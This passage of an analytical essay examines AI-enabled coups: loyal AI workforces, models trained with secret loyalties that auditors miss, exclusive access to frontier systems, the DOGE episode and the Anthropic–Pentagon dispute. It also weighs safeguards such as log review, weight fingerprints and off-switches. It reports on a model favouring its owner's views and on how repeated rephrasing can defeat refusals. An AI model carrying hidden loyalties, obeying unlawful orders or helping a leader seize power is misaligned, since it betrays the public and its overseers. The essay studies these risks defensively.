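Holding office also makes Qi's bet more favorable. A leader who oversteps can often retreat and call the episode a legal dispute, so he loses little if his early steps fail. If the gain from success, *B*, is 1 and the loss from failure, *C*, is only 0.25, acting is worthwhile at any chance of success above 20%. He risks much more once he sends troops, as Yoon's life sentence shows.

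### Three advantages for insiders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think the most likely perpetrators of an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. Their 2025 Forethought paper describes three advantages that AI could give these people.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and clerks, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. AI systems that replaced them might do neither. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first. The robots will carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody has planned a coup. In an August 2025 AXRP interview,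 *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that programming American military robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current law.

Another is secret loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users while advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive whose engineers have been replaced by obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to weapons they designed for an army. Testing the weapons when the army buys them might be too late, because the loyalty would have been introduced years earlier.

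The last is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Training costs are rising, and a company whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead of its rivals. Managers may also decide that the most dangerous abilities are unsafe for ordinary employees but keep access themselves. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and some only internally. They warn that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, a company builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

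Davidson told AXRP that 10% of the machines could be enough for an insider if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is Singh's coordination game with machines in place of officers. An instruction to stay out of politics favours whoever moves first, even though it sounds neutral.

### How far the evidence goes

All three advantages require AI well beyond what existed in 2025, able to outperform top human experts in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. Loyal workforces and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to give AI important roles. Forethought does not assume that only one company leads, that the country is a democracy, or that researchers know how to make AI do what its developers intend. If they don't, a coup leader might seize power with AI systems that later take it from him.

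Secret loyalties have the most direct technical evidence. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, reports that researchers can already train them into models with published weights, and that auditors who see only the models' answers can miss them. The paper also mentions a commercial model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users caught searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI blamed the model's own reasoning and changed its instructions. This shows that a model can favour its owner without anyone planning it, but users noticed within days, and searching for someone's opinions is very different from helping him seize power.

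*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* asks how many situations trigger a model's secret loyalty and how closely its creator has specified the resulting action. A model that does one fixed thing after one password would be fairly simple to build. A coup would require a model that recognises many situations and improvises, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one. A commenter on the article doubts that "loyalty" suits language models, because they lack the continuity of a person. This objection is weaker if the same training shapes every copy, since each could favour the same person without remembering him.

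Evidence on exclusive access has grown since Forethought published its paper. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that the model makes some coups more plausible because targeted disruption would take fewer people. Plotters would still have to convince officers that the coup had succeeded.

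Estimates of the overall risk are mostly guesswork. The description of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview with Davidson, gives AI-enabled coups an estimated likelihood of 10% over 30 years, or about 0.35% a year if the risk is the same every year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that catastrophe would follow, so any such forecast also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

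Some readers questioned whether preventing these coups should be a priority. When Forethought's paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader compared a takeover by a person with a takeover by AI. The reader assumed that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad and would rule out an AI takeover. If the harm from an AI takeover is set at 1, raising the probability of a human takeover by a small amount *ε* adds 0.1*ε* to the expected harm and removes *Pε*, where *P* is the chance of an AI takeover. When *P* is above 10%, making a human takeover more likely therefore seems to reduce expected harm overall.

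Another commenter replied that the two risks are linked. A coup leader would have to trust AI to seize power for him, and he could hardly ask people to supervise it, since most would oppose him. If the AI then handed him power, it was probably under control, and without his coup there would most likely have been no takeover of either kind. So the saving would be much smaller than *Pε*. I find this reply persuasive. Even if it is wrong, several of the proposed remedies, such as checking models for hidden aims, would reduce both risks.

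### A coup without tanks?

In February 2025 the historian Timothy Snyder argued that insiders were already carrying out a digital coup in the United States. Musk's associates had entered computer systems at several federal agencies, including the Treasury's payment system. Snyder's essay, which the Santa Barbara Independent (2025) republished, describes a couple of dozen young men in civilian clothes who got into the systems by using technical jargon and vague references to orders from above. If armed men in camouflaged Tesla trucks had stormed government departments instead, he writes, Americans would have recognised it as a coup, and it would have failed.

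Snyder argues that power is now "more digital than physical", and that officials and buildings exist largely to protect the workings of the computers. He considers the entry illegal because Musk held no office that could authorise it. He also argues that anyone who can stop payments can cancel laws, since Congress governs largely by deciding what to spend. Ben-Ghiat (2025), another historian, likewise called it a new kind of coup and stressed that federal employees had been locked out of their own systems. The economist Paul Krugman described it as an attempted self-coup by Musk and President Trump.

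Krugman's term fits the facts better. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, the target of a coup is the chief executive, and here the chief executive had invited the team in. On his first day in office, Trump had signed an order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology and make the government more productive. The order required agencies to give DOGE access to their unclassified systems as far as the law allowed. On the government's account, an elected president had sent staff to inspect his own departments. The Treasury told Congress that the team could only read the payment data, although officials later admitted in court that one member had mistakenly been given edit access for a short time.

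Court rulings give Snyder some support on legality, but they dealt with narrower questions than whether a coup was under way. A federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the team's access to the Treasury's payment systems on 8 February, and another extended the block two weeks later. In March a judge in Maryland found that Musk had probably exercised powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers, but an appeals court suspended that ruling. In June the Supreme Court allowed DOGE to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

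Later events also count against his prediction that Trump himself would stay in office only as long as Musk allowed. Musk left the government at the end of May and within days was quarrelling publicly with Trump, who went on governing. Musk's influence had come from the president's backing, and control of computers did not make up for losing it.

The episode still suggests that apparent authority can be more effective than force for gaining access to government computer systems. Fourteen armed soldiers at Türksat couldn't make the staff give them what they wanted, while Musk's unarmed associates got much further because employees believed, or feared, that the orders were genuine. A president who wanted to misuse a government data center would probably also send people with letters of appointment.

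Snyder returned to the subject in April 2026 in *The Next Coup Attempt*, warning that the longer a war lasts, the more likely someone is to exploit it for a coup attempt. Forethought also worries about wars, because they give governments an excuse to deploy military AI before anyone has checked whom it obeys.

### One command or several

A government that fears raids may want to put all its advanced computing under one command with excellent guards. That would help against outsiders, but whoever ran the command would control all of it. The table compares this arrangement with five separate operators, using invented figures. Outsiders have a 2% chance of seizing the single command and a 10% chance of seizing each of the five, which have weaker guards. The head of any operator has a 5% chance of abusing it.

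| | One command | Five operators, one is enough for a coup | Five operators, three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders seize enough | 2% | 41% | 0.9% |
| Insiders abuse enough | 5% | 23% | 0.1% |

Dividing the machines among several operators makes both dangers worse if plotters need to control only one operator, and reduces both if they need three. How many they need depends on what the AI does. If it mainly supplies labour, plotters who control a fifth of it should lose to those who control the rest. But a superior hacking tool could do its damage from a single copy. Forethought therefore recommends sharing AI's strategic abilities widely, giving its hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and having several government bodies oversee weapons research.

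Forethought also worries that nobody outside a single national AI project would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and that the army would depend on one supplier. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best systems. But one project could make foreign theft harder and remove the pressure to race, so Forethought accepts centralisation where other risks make it necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that many parties, within and across countries, should keep access to the most advanced AI.

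The calculation assumes that the five operators are independent, but if one president can give orders to all five, he can treat them as a single command.

### Forcing a company to cooperate

The United States came close to testing that power in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business.

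About an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label after the deadline passed. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The government punished Anthropic without seizing its model weights or anything else. It is legally unclear whether the government could use the 1950 act to make a company retrain a model or remove its limits.

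The dispute was about contract terms, and neither side was attempting a coup, but it shows a weakness in relying on several suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, saying it contained similar limits. A leader with worse intentions could keep asking until a company agreed. If each of five companies independently has a 70% chance of refusing an improper demand, the chance that all five refuse is 17%.

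### Which safeguards would survive

Forethought's main remedies are meant for democracies. The table shows how a leader might get around each one and what could slow him down. Its entries are judgments, since no government has tried these remedies against a leader attempting a coup.

| Remedy | How a leader could get round it | What could slow him |
|---|---|---|
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | Favour the most obliging supplier | Rival systems already in service |
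| Require several officials to approve orders | Replace them with allies | Fixed terms, or approval of new appointments by the legislature |
| Give the legislature and courts oversight | Withhold information or ignore rulings | Auditors with direct access to the systems |
| Train AI to refuse unlawful orders | Have it retrained or replaced | Independent checks that nobody has changed the model |
| Avoid a single national project | Declare an emergency and merge the companies | Companies, courts and allies that resist |

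Requiring approval from several officials is the easiest safeguard to undo quietly. Forethought suggests that using large groups of autonomous weapons should require several people's consent, with more people needed for bigger decisions, and that a court could perhaps have a veto. Alternatively, junior officers could each command a small group, so a general who wanted to use many weapons would need the cooperation of officers who might refuse. The second design is harder to subvert because a leader would have to replace hundreds of officers instead of a committee.

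Independent checks can require little effort. After training a model, its developer can calculate a short fingerprint from the weights and store copies of it in several places. Any later change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints would reveal whether somebody had altered the model after the audit, but not whether a secret loyalty was there from the start. Stix and colleagues also want each company to have a board and a technical team that supervise its internal use of AI. A chief executive who appointed both could weaken them, so they would need members he couldn't dismiss.

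Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argue that he can't remove all of them alone. A government can't rewrite its contract with a supplier on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information and their say in decisions. Safeguards that impose little burden also give him less excuse to abolish them. The Anthropic dispute weakens the point about contracts, because a government can still punish a supplier for insisting on the agreed terms.

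Their better reply is that many people would seize power only if an easy chance came along. Suppose 20 leaders in 100 would take such a chance, but only four of them would spend years dismantling safeguards to create one. Safeguards that any determined leader could remove would still cut attempts from 20 to four. Removing safeguards also takes time and is hard to hide, so a president who dismissed the auditors of his army's AI would warn judges, generals and legislators who were still undecided about him.

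The paper also expresses hope that leaders will accept limits before they know who will be in a position to seize power, since each would otherwise risk being ruled by someone else. This works best early, because a president who already controls the leading AI project knows that he is the one in that position. One LessWrong reader raised the possibility that leaders who took the danger seriously would put their own allies in charge of AI companies and justify this as prevention. Rules that give seats to the opposition would make this harder than rules that only require supervision.

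### Machines that defend the constitution

AI could also make coups harder. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, researcher Carl Shulman said robot forces could let whoever controls them seize a country, or make a coup almost impossible if they reliably uphold the constitution.

Singh's account of why coups work supports the hopeful version. Unlike a wavering brigade commander, a machine that always defended the lawful government would keep defending it no matter who was winning. Plotters couldn't sway it with threats or promotions, or by capturing the television station. In Davidson's example, 10% of the force can win because the other 90% stand aside. If the 90% resisted, the plotters would be outnumbered nine to one.

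Such machines would have to know what the law requires during the crisis. When Yoon declared martial law, the National Assembly took about two and a half hours to vote against it, and courts took more than a year to convict him. A robot at the Assembly's gate would have had to decide within minutes. It might do better with a few simple rules agreed beforehand, such as never keeping legislators out of their own building. Forethought tentatively suggests an even simpler rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any human uprising.

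The AI models would also have to keep refusing when someone rephrased the order. If a model refuses an unlawful request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding. If reviewers checking the logs catch 5% of the failed attempts and stop the person immediately, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%. Forethought recommends such reviews partly because requests that look innocent individually may look suspicious together.

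Somebody must still be able to correct the robots. If their designers misunderstood the constitution, or voters lawfully amended it, robots that nobody could change might fight the legitimate government. Several branches of the state could share control over updates, but an emergency switch is harder to safeguard. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. If a leader alone controlled that switch, he could begin a coup by turning off the robots that defend the constitution.

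If the leader already controls the AI, his opponents have more reason than he does to go to the data center. Cutting its power could deprive him of whatever the site runs, unless a second site takes over.
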